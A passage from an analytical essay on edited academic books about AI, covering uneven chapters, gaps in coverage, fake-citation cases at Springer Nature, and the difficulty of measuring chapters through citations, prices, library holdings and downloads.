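- Daniel Seng and Tan Cheng Han conclude that an AI system cannot at present be a legal agent, someone with authority to act for another person. They would treat it as an instrument of whoever uses it.
- Kelvin Low and two co-authors ask when a machine should count as a legal person, and resist distorting existing concepts to fit AI.
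- Nadia Banteka argues for inverting the usual spectrum for assigning legal personality when the candidate is an AI system.

Anselmo Reyes, meanwhile, is optimistic about "robot trustees". A trustee normally owns the property in the trust, and only a legal person can own property, so a robot trustee in the strict sense would need to be a legal person, which AI systems are not. Wong described these chapters one at a time without comparing them, so his readers don't learn whether the authors knew they disagreed.

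In the handbook of critical studies, Kajava and Sawhney advise writers to avoid hyperbole about AI and to drop words such as "agency" and "autonomy", because these distract from the people who build and run the systems. Thirteen chapters earlier, Chiodo uses such hyperbole, describing AI as omnipresent, omniscient, omnipotent and inscrutable, presumably to criticise the power of technology companies. Rudolph called Chiodo's passage "fabulous" and reported Kajava and Sawhney's advice without objection.

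Some chapters only appear to contradict each other. In the responsible-AI handbook, Antje von Ungern-Sternberg holds that the law already prohibits discriminatory AI, while Christiane Wendehorst considers liability for violations of fundamental rights largely unexplored. Going by Franklin's summaries, both can be right, because a law can forbid discrimination without settling which company must pay for it. A cross-reference would be enough to explain this to a reader who looks up only one of the chapters.

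Repetition also occurs between books. Bell lists ten other Cambridge handbooks on law and technology dated 2021 or later, two of them still forthcoming when he wrote. Larry DiMatteo co-edited three of the ten. Ugo Pagallo wrote for both the private-law and the generative-AI handbooks. Because one press publishes so many similar books, readers will probably find the same introduction to machine learning and the same account of the EU's AI Act more than once.

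Disagreement is useful when authors respond to each other, as they do in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which prints critical replies after most chapters. None of the more recent books discussed here seems to have done the same, which is a pity, because a two-page reply takes far less work than another chapter.

### Gaps in coverage

Reviewers are much more willing to point out omissions than bad arguments. Rudolph recommended the critical-studies handbook "unreservedly", but found that all but four of its 127 contributors worked in Western countries. Of those four, two worked in South Africa, one in Japan and one in India. He accepted that editors might struggle to find critical theorists of AI elsewhere, but was less forgiving about China, a leading AI power with no contributor and, according to the index, only one page of discussion. The index also has a single entry for ChatGPT.

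Conference volumes have gaps for a different reason. Their editors depend on who came to speak. Bayındır's *Book review* (2025) covers *Data Protection, Privacy and Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a European conference in 2024. The book has a European perspective, apart from one chapter on Canadian employment law, and gives no overview of US AI regulation. Bayındır also found no substantial discussion of children's data, smart cities, automated content moderation or digital duplicates of people.

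The conference also shaped the chapters that were included. The opening chapter starts from the event's visual identity and runs to no more than ten pages, while a later one, on AI risk assessments in the EU's border and migration databases, runs to 44. Several contributors discuss police use of AI, and several criticise the AI Act for putting product safety ahead of fundamental rights. According to Bayındır, these criticisms reinforce each other, though a reader who goes straight through the book might also find them repetitive.

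The publisher of the Oxford handbook, edited by Bullock and colleagues, promises "a global perspective". The chapter titles mention US–China relations, the European Union, NATO and the Global South, but no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. They also don't mention copyright, education or the environment. The chapters may well cover these subjects anyway. No title mentions language models either, but the main example in Shevlane's chapter is GPT-3.

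A gap counts against a book only if its title covers the missing subject and the contributors could have known about it. So it is fair to criticize the 2018 volume for lacking a chapter on interpretability, but not for lacking one on ChatGPT. Books also go out of date in ways no editor could have prevented. Bell, writing in the year the generative-AI handbook came out, noted that some of the regulations it described had already changed.

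### Two chapters compared

The chapters by Omohundro and Jilk in the 2018 volume can be compared fairly because both reason about an abstract agent that acts to achieve something, so any differences between them don't come only from their subjects. The answers for Jilk come from his preprint.

| Question | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Jilk, *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* |
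|---|---|---|
| Does the author make a new claim? | Yes, but in 2008, ten years before the book | Partly; he proves something that Yudkowsky had already mentioned |
| What is the evidence? | Step-by-step reasoning in words, partly from economics | A proof from Rice's theorem, with a small gap |
| Does the author define his terms? | Yes, in words; a "drive" is a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it | Yes, in the notation of sets |
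| Does he respond to other chapters? | He had little chance to; only Joy's and Kurzweil's were older | Barely; he cites one of the eleven reprints |

Omohundro makes a broad claim about nearly all advanced AI, but critics can resist his argument by denying that real programs resemble his agent. Jilk's claim is harder to resist but narrower, so neither chapter is simply better.

The two chapters are closely related. Omohundro's self-improving AI is a case of Jilk's problem of successors, and Jilk's theorem limits the kind of safety proof that Omohundro later recommended. Yet Jilk's preprint does not cite *The Basic AI Drives*. The author or the editor could have explained the connection in one paragraph.

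We can infer little about the other 26 chapters from these two. If seven of the 28 were poor, someone who picked two at random would miss all seven with probability 21/28 × 20/27, or about 56 per cent. Omohundro's and Jilk's chapters weren't a random sample, since both had circulated before the book, and authors who release their work early may be more confident in it. Comparing the two can show that one obvious connection went unmade, but not how often that happened or which subjects the editor left out.

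### Why editors produce uneven books

The most obvious cause is that most contributors, unlike those in Müller's journal issue, don't compete for their places. Editors invite them and hope to get a chapter from each. Invitation can work well because it lets an editor approach the best person on each subject. But the editor has to choose authors by their past work, and good scholars sometimes write dull chapters, particularly for a format that earns them little credit.

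Editors are also reluctant to reject a weak draft because that leaves a gap in the book, and the finished chapters go further out of date while editors wait for a replacement. The reason to accept a weak draft is unusually strong in AI, where a year's delay can make a chapter obsolete.

The editors' workload also matters. Lindgren was the only editor of his handbook, which has 76 chapters. Spending two days on each chapter to read the draft, write comments and check the revision would have taken him 152 working days, or about seven months of full-time work. The seven editors of the Oxford handbook averaged seven chapters each, which is far more manageable, though it also meant that different people set the standard in different sections.

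Finally, contributors from different disciplines have different ideas about what counts as evidence. Rudolph describes two contrasting examples from Lindgren's handbook. Birhane and Talat report on a project to revive the Māori language, in which 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days. Its developers used the recordings to build a speech recognition model that was 86 per cent accurate. Pop Stefanija investigated the data that technology companies held about her, and found that she could sometimes discover what they had but almost never how it would affect her. One person's case is enough to show that a company's disclosures leave important questions unanswered, and an accuracy figure could not have shown this. A statistician might still dismiss her project as a sample of one.

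An editor needs to know several fields to make such judgements fairly. The contributors to the generative-AI handbook include computer scientists, electrical engineers, criminal lawyers and specialists in journalism. Probably no single person could spot a subtle mistake in all of their chapters.

These explanations fit what editors and publishers report about the process, but they are still inferences. To test them directly, specialists could rate invited and openly submitted chapters on the same subjects without knowing which were which. The test would also need to include reprints, since an editor who chooses a published paper has already seen the finished text and should be able to avoid the weakest chapters.

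### When publishers' checks fail

The clearest recent case of uneven chapters involves references, which are easier to check than arguments. In December 2025, The Times' *Publisher under fire after ‘fake’ citations found in AI ethics guide* reported on *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI*, a Springer Nature book in which each chapter has a different set of authors. Guillaume Cabanac, a University of Toulouse computer scientist who specialises in detecting fake papers, checked two chapters with a program that looks for invented references. He could not trace at least 11 of the 21 references in the first chapter and 8 of the 11 in chapter 4. One was to a "Harvard AI Journal", which does not exist.

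Nathan Camp of New Mexico State University checked the book separately and reached similar conclusions. Some references seemed to combine details from several real papers. He thought the authors had probably used AI to produce these references, but that nobody could be sure. Six other chapters appeared accurate. The Times quoted a Springer Nature executive as saying the company's integrity team was investigating the case as a priority.

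The contrast between the chapters is what makes this case useful. Someone who had sampled one of the accurate ones would have had no reason to distrust the book. Until recently, that is roughly how publishers worked. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026), the usual practice in the industry has been for a human reviewer to read only the proposal and one chapter. In a book of 28 chapters, that would leave 27 for the volume editor to check alone. (The 2018 volume came from a different publisher, and nothing suggests that its references are false.)

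Single-author books can also contain invented references. *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reported that the company withdrew a single-author book on machine learning after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references. Retracting an edited volume raises different problems. Stephanie Kinnan, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, told Retraction Watch that publishers find books complicated to retract because they have to decide what to do about individual chapters when the rest of the book is unaffected. Withdrawing the whole volume punishes contributors who did nothing wrong, while withdrawing one chapter leaves it in the printed copies that libraries already hold.

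Springer Nature investigated 124 books for integrity problems in 2022 and 210 in 2025, its research integrity adviser, Svetlana Kleiner, told a conference. It opened another 81 investigations in 2026 by mid-April, a pace of almost 280 a year. The 210 investigations equal about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 14,500 books the company published in 2025, although some of the investigated books must have come out earlier. An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and part of the increase may come from closer checking. The figures also cover every subject and every kind of book.

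Kleiner said that Springer Nature was "moving away from systems based on trust" and considering changes to its peer review of books. The company has also decided to publish notices of concern during investigations. Kinnan went further, telling Retraction Watch that publishers would have to review each chapter much as journals review articles, which she admitted would be more laborious. A handbook with two referees per chapter would need dozens of people willing to write reports. Publishers already complain about the labour that multi-author books require, so they may prefer software that checks references. Such software would have caught the "Harvard AI Journal", but it could not judge whether Casey and Niblett are too optimistic about contracts.

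### Is variety the point?

Many scholars would say that complaints about unevenness misunderstand the format. Readers usually want only one or two chapters, and they choose a multi-author book for its several points of view. Bell thought it "a good thing" that the generative-AI handbook was more discursive than dogmatic, and thought it should not try to be a treatise. Bayındır thought that the mix of topics and perspectives in the data protection volume preserved the atmosphere of the conference, and that the questions it raised were as valuable as its conclusions. In an excerpt printed by the publisher, Macnish recommends the Oxford handbook (Bullock and colleagues) for showing how different disciplines see the problem.

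This is a good defence of differences in technical level, since a student interested in adversarial examples can read Kurakin's chapter in the 2018 volume and skip Frenkel's. It also justifies much of the disagreement between authors, because a book on an unsettled subject would be misleading if everyone in it agreed.

Weak arguments and false references are still faults. If anything, they do more harm to someone who reads a single chapter, because that person relies entirely on the editor's selection and won't see the neighbouring chapter that might have corrected the error.

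Gaps matter most to readers who use a book as a survey, so their importance depends on what the publisher promised. The 2018 volume has a broad title but is not presented as a handbook, and much of its appeal is its unusual mix. Gaps are harder to excuse in a book of almost 1,100 pages that is presented as a handbook with a global perspective.

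## Are the chapters cited?

Most book chapters get few citations, and a small number get a great many. Nobody appears to have published citation counts for each chapter of either the 2018 volume or the Oxford handbook, so most of the relevant evidence comes from studies of academic books in general. Those studies seem to disagree, largely because they count different things.

A citation here means an entry in one publication's reference list that points to another publication. Citation indexes are databases that collect reference lists and count the citations. Web of Science, for example, requires a subscription and covers selected journals and books, while Google Scholar is free and gathers scholarly texts from across the web. The same chapter can have very different citation counts in the two indexes.

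### One psychologist's record

In 2012 Dorothy Bishop, a professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, looked up her publications in Google Scholar and ranked them by citations. She separated her experimental articles from her reviews and theoretical articles, because her chapters were mostly like the second group. The chapters ranked far below both groups, and Bishop concluded that anyone who writes a chapter might as well "bury it in a hole in the ground". Anderson (2012), in *Bury Your Writing*, put the chapters' average at about a third of the "citation rank" of her articles. Ranks are positions in a list, so this doesn't mean that the chapters had a third as many citations.

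Comparing one person's publications holds the author's ability and reputation roughly constant. But authors choose what to put in a chapter and what to send to a journal, and that choice may explain part of the gap. Phil Davis, commenting on Anderson's post, objected that Bishop had assumed her chapters and articles were of equal quality. He also distrusted Google Scholar's counts, and thought it a warning sign that her experimental articles were cited as much as her reviews. One psychologist's record is also weak evidence about fields where books matter more.

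Bishop blamed access. She thought some of her best writing was in chapters, but that few people would go to the trouble of getting hold of a book. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive whose own chapters had also gone unnoticed, pointed out that readers manage to find journal articles behind paywalls. He blamed the way chapters are packaged. Readers had long been able to search for and obtain single journal articles, while chapters stayed inside books whose catalogue entries described only the whole book. Journals also appear regularly, and the new results they print draw attention to the review articles beside them.

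People in publishing and research suggested other causes in the comments on his post. David Wojick guessed that scholars prefer to cite work that has survived a high rejection rate, and editors seldom reject chapters. Seth Leopold noted that in his field, orthopaedic surgery, the trainees and practising surgeons who buy books are not the people who write papers.

The remedy depends on which of them is right. If access is the problem, the contributors to the Oxford handbook who released preprints have largely solved it for themselves. If packaging is the problem, a publisher can help by giving every chapter its own web page. Neither remedy would do much about Wojick's problem, and if Leopold is right, even a widely read chapter might have few citations. *Is writing a book chapter a waste of time* (Thomson, 2012) also has this last possibility as its main point. Pat Thomson, who works on education,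 replied to Bishop that students and practitioners use edited books heavily, and that citation indexes miss much of that use.

### What the large databases show

Leydesdorff and Felt (2012) were more encouraging, reporting in *Edited Volumes, Monographs and Book Chapters in the Book Citation Index* that chapters in edited volumes can attract a great many citations. They searched Web of Science on 31 March 2012, soon after "book chapter" became a searchable category, and found 19,017 chapters in its older indexes, which were built mainly from journals. These chapters had an average of 19.3 citations each; 838 (4.4 per cent) had at least a hundred, and 30.5 per cent had none.

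However, these chapters were unusual. The database also classified 817 of the 838 most successful ones as reviews, and biomedical subjects dominated the sample. Some of the "chapters" were not from edited volumes in the ordinary sense. Leydesdorff and Felt found that the database classed as book chapters 127 items from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, a series that publishes survey articles once a year. Joe Kraus, who also commented on Anderson's post, asked whether such annual series are books or journals, since many libraries treat them as books and many databases index them as journals. They are also among the most prestigious places to publish a review. The 19,017 chapters therefore show that a text labelled a "chapter" can still be well cited, but they are a poor guide to a book like Yampolskiy's.

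Leydesdorff and Felt then analysed whole books in the new Book Citation Index. The 12,706 books in the social sciences and humanities had an average of 7.1 citations each, and 65 per cent had at least one. Books in the sciences averaged 5.3, and only 38 per cent had any. These figures do not include citations to the books' chapters. They also mostly cover monographs, because Leydesdorff and Felt left out about 7,000 books without an identifiable author, which were edited volumes.

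The most discouraging main result comes from a much larger study, *Nine Million Book Items and Eleven Million Citations* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2019). It used data on 445.8 million citations, released in November 2018 by OpenCitations, an organisation that publishes citation data for anyone to use. Books received less than 4 per cent of citations in every year tabulated, and 97.96 per cent of books had fewer than ten citations.

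"Books" is misleading here, because Zhu's team used the word for anything that publishers had registered as a monograph, edited book, reference work, book series, chapter or section of a book. An edited volume with 28 chapters could therefore count as 29 items. The team did not report how many of its 9.3 million items were chapters, but they were probably the majority. If so, the 97.96 per cent describes chapters better than it describes books.

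| | Book items, including chapters | Journal articles | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 9.3 million | 71.2 million | 4.5 million |
| Share with no citations | 83% | 54% | 67% |
| Average citations | 1.22 | 5.68 | 1.80 |
| Median, leaving out items with none | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Share with fewer than ten | 97.96% | 87.12% | 96.79% |

The headline result is less alarming beside the columns for journal articles and conference papers. Most articles also have fewer than ten citations, and conference papers are cited only slightly more than book items. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, so they may have less to lose from writing a chapter than Bishop did. That inference is shaky because the data include a citation only if both works have a DOI, a permanent identifier that lets software link a reference to the work it names, and many machine-learning conference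 papers have none.

The same rule affects books. In 2012 Bill Kasdorf, a consultant to book publishers, commented on Anderson's post that most books had no DOI, let alone one for each chapter, and that publishers often asked him what a DOI was. Zhu and colleagues' data exclude chapters without a DOI and all citations to them.

The two studies' figures, 30.5 per cent of chapters without citations in one and 83 per cent of book items in the other, are compatible because they describe different populations. Web of Science had selected the chapters Leydesdorff and Felt studied, whereas almost any publisher can register a chapter. The chapters in the two AI books fall somewhere between these populations, since both books come from established publishers and include well-known authors, but neither belongs to an annual review series.

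Citation counts also depend on a chapter's age. According to Zhu's team, about 80 per cent of book items reach their best year for citations within eight years of publication, compared with five years for articles and conference papers. The 2018 volume is now eight years old, but the printed Oxford handbook is only two, so citations to many of its chapters may still be rising. Book items don't seem to keep being cited for longer than articles, however, since both take a similar time to collect half of all their citations.

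### Does a low count matter?

Terry Clague, a senior publisher at Routledge, accepts that Bishop's chapters had fewer citations but denies that this makes them worthless. He acknowledges his interest as a publisher. Routledge, like CRC Press, belongs to Taylor & Francis. He compares scholars who write only for citations to musicians who release only singles, and says some album tracks take years to become popular. Similarly, a library may buy a book for one or two chapters and later find others more valuable. He adds that authors can try things in a chapter that a journal would consider out of scope, and that a specialist article in a highly ranked journal may never reach colleagues in other fields.

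Clague's album comparison suits the 2018 volume fairly well, since probably no journal would have published both Frenkel's essay on trauma and Portugal's work on robot security. But Clague gives no evidence that neglected chapters often gain recognition later. Zhu and colleagues' figures offer him only mild support, because citations to book items do peak later, but most book items are never cited. His stronger point is that citation practices vary between disciplines.

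*Has Digital Open Access Made Book Chapters Comparable to Academic Journals?* (Dunleavy, 2023) reports that in 2013 chapters accounted for more than one in eight citations in sociology, media studies, history, geography and law, and for nearly a quarter in philosophy. If that is still roughly true, Seth Lazar's philosophical chapter on power in the Oxford handbook is much more likely to be cited than a chapter on adversarial examples, whose likely readers are computer scientists.

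Patrick Dunleavy mainly argues that, since Bishop wrote, open-access chapters have become as visible and usable as open-access articles. When a publisher puts an edited book online for free, he says, each chapter can have its own page and DOI. Readers can download it in one click, teachers can add it to a reading list, and authors can circulate the final text from the first day. If the book is behind a paywall, authors may have to wait years before they can post even an unedited version.

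Dunleavy's argument is plausible, but it concerns visibility. He is editor-in-chief of the open-access publisher LSE Press, and he presents no new citation counts to show that scholars cite open chapters as often as articles. His argument also doesn't cover the published versions of the two main AI books, which aren't open access. It applies better to the free preprints by Shevlane, Dobbe, and Whittlestone and Clarke.

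In a few years, it will be possible to test fairly directly how open access affects citations. Nathalie Smuha's 2025 Cambridge handbook is free to download and overlaps in subject with the Oxford one, so someone could compare citations to chapters on similar topics the same number of years after publication. Oxford chapters with preprints would need to be a separate group, or the comparison would understate the effect of open access.

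### The book or its chapters?

An edited volume's citation count depends on whether it includes citations of individual chapters. Some authors cite the whole book under the editors' names, but many cite a single chapter under the chapter author's name. The policy paper *Embodied AI*, for instance, cites Korinek and Juelfs's chapter from the Oxford handbook by its own title and page numbers. A search for the book's editors would miss that citation.

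*Searching for citations of chapters in an edited volume*, a guide on Anne-Wil Harzing's website, explains how to find both kinds of citation. Harzing, a management scholar, developed Publish or Perish, a free program that retrieves citation counts from Google Scholar. The guide's example is the *Handbook of Organization Studies*, which Stewart Clegg, Cynthia Hardy and Walter Nord edited in 1996.

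The first step is to search Google Scholar for the three editors as joint authors. This found 397 citations to the handbook as a whole. It also found 327 citations to single chapters, spread over 22 entries, because Google Scholar had wrongly listed the editors as co-authors of those chapters. The second step is to search for the book's title, in quotation marks, in the journal-name field, limited to the book's copyright year. This found 2,115 more citations to chapters, about three-quarters of the total of 2,839. Citations to the whole book made up just under 14 per cent of the total.

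Even if the two searches counted some chapter citations twice, the result would hardly change, because removing all 327 from the total raises the book's share only to about 16 per cent. The bigger limitation is that this is one successful handbook in one field, and Harzing may have picked it because the difference was so large.

Leydesdorff and Felt give a more ordinary example, a social-science volume from 2005 with eight chapters. In Web of Science, the book as a whole had nine citations and its chapters had 21, so 30 per cent of the citations were to the whole book. One chapter had eight citations and none of the others had more than four, so the top three chapters together had between 12 and 16 of the 21, or 57 to 76 per cent. The average was 2.6 citations per chapter, but the median may have been as low as one.

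In Google Scholar, the same volume had 21 citations as a whole. A different chapter was cited most, with 23 citations, and the next most cited had 18. So the choice of index can change both which chapter seems most important and how important it seems.

### One chapter in several databases

Dafoe's chapter opens the Oxford handbook and defines the subject. AMiner, a Chinese database of scholarly papers, lists the chapter with one citation and three views.

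One citation is surprisingly low for a chapter by such a prominent author, and AMiner's count may be wrong. AMiner lists the chapter as "AI Governance" and dates it to 2023. Dafoe's website dates it to 2022 and uses the same title as the printed book, "AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses". On the same page, he recommends a 2020 essay, "AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact". Software that matches references by author and title could easily fail to connect the chapter's long and short titles, or could assign a citation to the wrong text.

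The *Allan Dafoe* page on Rankless, a website that draws on the open scholarly database OpenAlex, displays 20 of Dafoe's 51 papers. The handbook chapter is not among them, though it could be one of the other 31. Dafoe's citation count also depends heavily on the counting rule. The page gives him 9,700 citations in total but only 2,300 "indexed" ones, which are citations from papers in the database that have themselves been cited.

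Under the stricter rule, some of his journal articles on AI have small numbers too:

- a survey of experts on when AI will exceed human performance (2018) has 330;
- an article on AI and other strategic assets, such as oil (2021), has 23;
- one comparing AI with electricity as a military technology (2023) has 9;
- one on global politics and AI governance (2018) has 5.

A chapter with five or ten citations would be normal in this group. AMiner's single citation isn't comparable with these numbers because the two sites differ in coverage and rules.

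| Where the chapter appears | Title | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMiner | AI Governance | 2023 | 1 |
| Rankless, using OpenAlex | Not among the 20 works displayed | – | – |
| Dafoe's website | AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses | 2022 | None given |
| Bullock and colleagues, Indian edition | AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses | 2025 | None given |

One chapter's citation count is not enough to calculate a median or the top three chapters' share of citations, or to estimate how often the other 76 chapters in the two books have been cited. The University of Bath's research website, using SciVal, a commercial research assessment tool, lists three citations for *Introduction to the Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence*. That count does not help much either, because it is for a different book, and readers who want to refer to an editor's general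 view may cite the book rather than its introduction.

### How the citations scatter

Citations to chapters in these two books are harder to count than most because so many of the chapters exist in more than one version. Shevlane, for example, posted his preprint on 13 January 2022 and revised it that April, and GovAI announced the "new paper" in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* before the handbook was published. Anyone who wrote about structured access in 2022 or 2023 would most naturally have cited the preprint, and some authors will have kept citing it out of habit or because it is free.

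The preprint has its own DOI, which the preprint server obtained from a registry called DataCite. Zhu and colleagues analysed data that include a citation only if both works have DOIs from Crossref, a different registry that academic publishers use. An index of that kind would leave out every citation to Shevlane's preprint. Google Scholar tries to group the versions of a text and add up their citations, but it can miss a version, particularly if the title has changed.

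The delay between online and printed versions can also cause genuine citations to be deleted. Zhu's team removed any citation in which the citing work was older than the cited work, reasoning that the dates must be wrong. They recognised that such citations can occur when someone cites a preprint before its formal publication. If a database dates an Oxford chapter to 2024, the same rule would delete a genuine citation to it from a 2023 paper.

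Sources give different dates for the handbook. One online bibliography lists it twice. The entry for Bullock and Hudson (2022), *The Oxford handbook on AI governance*, names two of the seven editors and has "on" in the title instead of "of". The entry for Bullock (2023) has the correct title but names only one editor. A university library in Prague dates the handbook to 2024. Writing "on" is a common mistake. GovAI used it in its announcement and Dafoe uses it on his website, perhaps because the working title had "on".

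Harzing's method can miss citations because of these variations. Her guide tells users to enter the book's exact title and copyright year. For the Oxford handbook, an exact title search would miss references that use "on" instead of "of", and a search limited to 2024 would miss references that give an earlier year for the online version. A search for all seven editors might miss references that name only one or two.

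Yampolskiy's 2018 book has a milder form of the problem, since library records split it between 2018 and 2019. Its eleven reprints are a much bigger complication. People usually cite Joy's warning from *Wired*, and most cite Omohundro's paper on AI drives from the 2008 conference proceedings, as they had for ten years before the book came out. These citations show that Yampolskiy chose influential texts, but not that anyone found them through his book.

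A book's citation count can also be too high. If Google Scholar groups the versions of Kurakin's paper on adversarial examples and files the group under the 2018 book, the book will appear to have every citation that the preprint has received. A reader could then conclude that the book was popular with machine-learning researchers, when most of them might never have opened it.

### What a usable count would need

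Counting the two books' 77 chapters properly would take one person a few days. A reasonable procedure would go like this:

1. Choose one index, and do all the searches on the same day or close to it, since the totals keep rising.
2. Search for each chapter by its author and a few distinctive words from the title, without limiting the year.
3. Search for the whole book separately, using the first editor's name and, for the Oxford handbook, both "on" and "of".
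4. Record citations to each preprint in their own column. Before adding the columns together, remove duplicates, because some papers cite both versions.
5. Treat the eleven reprints in the 2018 volume as a separate group.

Separating the reprints from the new chapters would change the result most. A citation count of all 28 chapters in Yampolskiy's book would almost certainly put reprints in the top three places and give them a very large share of the total. It would mostly measure how famous Joy, Omohundro, Kurakin and the other reprinted authors already were. The median for the seventeen new chapters would be a much better measure of whether scholars noticed the work first published in the book.

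For the Oxford handbook, the most useful comparison would be between chapters with and without an early preprint. If the chapters with preprints were cited much more even after excluding citations to the preprints, authors might simply have posted their strongest work early. If they were cited more only when those citations were included, Bishop's complaint about access would seem right, at least for this book. Either way, the count would be worth repeating in 2032, when the printed handbook will be eight years old.

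## Who reads these books, and in what form?

A citation does not show that anyone read the cited book, because authors can copy references from other people's lists. The Springer Nature book on generative AI even cites a "Harvard AI Journal" that doesn't exist. And as Thomson pointed out, many students and practitioners use edited books without citing them.

"Reading" a book can also mean opening the file briefly, reading one chapter, or reading the whole book. Few people will read a large handbook in full. If the Oxford handbook's 49 chapters average 8,000 words, the length Taylor & Francis asks for in its own handbooks, the book has about 390,000 words and would take 26 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reviewers have the most reason to finish such a book. Trazzi's chapter-by-chapter account of the 2018 volume is better evidence that someone read all of it than any download count would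 be.

Sales figures would at least show how many copies people and libraries bought, but academic publishers rarely release them. One exception is punctum books, a small open-access press that publishes statistics for its catalogue. It explains that its sales figures are easy to compare because each sale is one printed book. Its download figures are harder to compare because they come from several websites.

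### What the books cost

The Oxford handbook edited by Bullock and colleagues has 1,092 pages in print and weighs almost two kilograms. The hardback's US list price is $220, and a German bookseller offers the e-book for €157.99. The bookseller lists the target group as "College/higher education", and the same page includes an excerpt from a review in which Macnish recommends the handbook to undergraduates and to academics new to the field. Few undergraduates will spend that much on a starting point, so most will need a library copy or a free version of the chapter they want.

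Oxford's Indian branch released a hardback of Bullock and colleagues' book on 31 October 2025, for sale only in India and the surrounding territory where it holds rights. It costs 2,450 rupees, under $30 at the time and roughly an eighth of the US price. The gap suggests that the US price depends more on what university libraries will pay than on the cost of printing.

The trade catalogue Bookwire lists three prices, without explanation, for the digital edition of the 2018 volume edited by Yampolskiy: $64.95, $180 and $240. They may be for different licences, such as one for an individual and one for a library.

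Two collections on global risk make a useful comparison because they are free to download. *The Era of Global Risk*, edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), contains 11 commissioned essays on threats such as nuclear war, environmental breakdown and new technologies. *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by Beard and Hobson (2024), is a much longer collection of research from the same circle of researchers. Open Book Publishers, a nonprofit press, published both books, which came out of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Matthijs Maas, who contributed to the first book, also wrote a chapter on regulation for the Oxford handbook.

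| Book | Pages | Edition | Listed price | Free version of the whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* | 1,092 | Hardback | $220 | No |
| | | E-book | €157.99 | |
| | 1,096 | Indian hardback | 2,450 rupees | |
| *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* | – | Digital | $64.95, $180 or $240 | No |
| *The Era of Global Risk* | 334 | Print | €30.10 | Yes |
| *An Anthology of Global Risk* | 718 | E-book | €7.49 | Yes |
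| *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* | – | PDF | – | Yes |

The German bookseller that sells the Oxford e-book also sells *An Anthology of Global Risk* for €7.49, although a free version exists. Some buyers probably don't know about the free version, and others may prefer to get all their e-books from one shop.

The Oxford hardback costs about $4.50 a chapter, which is reasonable for the few people who want all 49. According to the page numbers in a German library record for Bullock and colleagues, Dafoe's chapter takes up 24 of 1,077 pages (about 2 per cent of the book), Lazar's on power takes up 12, and Acemoglu's on the harms of AI takes up 47. A buyer who wants one of these has to pay for the other 48 chapters too, unless the publisher's website sells it separately.

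### What is on the library shelf

University libraries are the main buyers, so their catalogues give some indication of demand. The shared catalogue of Bavaria's academic libraries lists three library codes for the printed handbook by Bullock and colleagues, including one for the university library in Bamberg, and two for the printed version of *The Technological Singularity*, edited by Callaghan and colleagues. A university library in Prague also lists the printed handbook. These numbers are small, but they cover only print, and a university that subscribes to the online edition has little reason to buy a printed copy too.

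A library can order a book before anyone has reviewed it. Cataloguers created the Bavarian record for the Oxford handbook on 16 October 2023, about six months before the e-book went on sale. Some chapters were already online by then, but a librarian choosing the printed book would have had to rely mainly on its title, its editors and Oxford's reputation.

Libraries may not have chosen their e-books title by title. The College of the Holy Cross in Massachusetts lists Callaghan and colleagues' *The Technological Singularity* as part of the Springer eBook Collection, with the note "Loaded electronically". Libraries usually buy such collections as packages, so the college's members can open the book even if no librarian or professor there asked for it.

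Free books enter catalogues even more easily. The Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, lists Beard and colleagues' *The Era of Global Risk* through the Directory of Open Access Books at no cost. Texas A&M University has an entry for a physical copy, which is a slightly better sign of interest because somebody had to obtain the book and shelve it when a free PDF was available.

Counting catalogue entries can also inflate the total. Princeton catalogues the online handbook by Bullock and colleagues as a database and lists another version separately, so a careless count would include Princeton twice. Loans would be much more informative than holdings, but libraries don't usually publish loan figures for individual titles, and even loan records wouldn't show how much of the book a borrower read.

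### Counting views and downloads

A publisher can count how often people open a chapter on its website, but some of them may have had no subscription and left after the abstract. Counts from other websites are even harder to interpret. The three views AMiner lists for Dafoe's chapter are probably visits to AMiner's own entry, so they don't show how many people opened the text on Oxford's site.

Another difficulty is that download totals don't show how many people downloaded something. The nine papers in Müller's journal issue on AI risk had about 20,000 downloads in their first year. The number of people was presumably somewhere between about 2,200, if everyone downloaded all nine papers, and 20,000, if everyone downloaded only one. These downloads also predate the book, so they reflect demand for the papers rather than the volume.

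The preprint server arXiv, where Shevlane, Dobbe, and Whittlestone and Clarke posted their chapters, does not publish download counts for individual papers. SSRN, a preprint server popular with lawyers and economists, does, and could provide figures for some of the Oxford handbook's legal and economic chapters. But adding those downloads to Oxford's chapter views would not give the number of readers, because anyone who opened both versions would be counted twice.

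Open-access publishers have more reason to release their figures, because downloads are the main way to show funders that a free book is useful. Open Book Publishers' *Our reach* explains how the press counts use of its titles and displays the results on each book's page. The figures come from its own website and from other places that host its books, including Google Books, the Internet Archive and the OAPEN Library, a collection of free academic books run from The Hague. They use three units:

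- A *download* is a copy of the file. Platforms differ on whether two downloads in quick succession from the same internet address count as one or two, and the press uses the lower figure where it can.
- A *visit* is one occasion on which someone opens the book online. The same person can make many.
- A *session* groups one person's visits together until there have been 30 minutes without activity.

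If someone opens a book at 10:00, 10:20, 10:45 and 14:00, that counts as four visits but two sessions. Someone else who downloads the PDF once and spends a month reading it counts as only one download, despite having read far more.

Open Book Publishers chose a strict definition of a session. COUNTER, the standard by which many publishers and libraries measure online use, ends a session much sooner and so counts more sessions. Two publishers could therefore report different totals for the same behaviour.

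UoL Press, the University of London's publisher, reports use of books on JSTOR and OAPEN in another unit, "item requests", which combine views and downloads. A person who downloads all 11 essays in *The Era of Global Risk* could generate 11 requests on a site that delivers the book chapter by chapter, but only one on a site that offers it as a single PDF. An edited volume may therefore look more popular than a monograph simply because it is divided into more items.

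### An open book and a closed one

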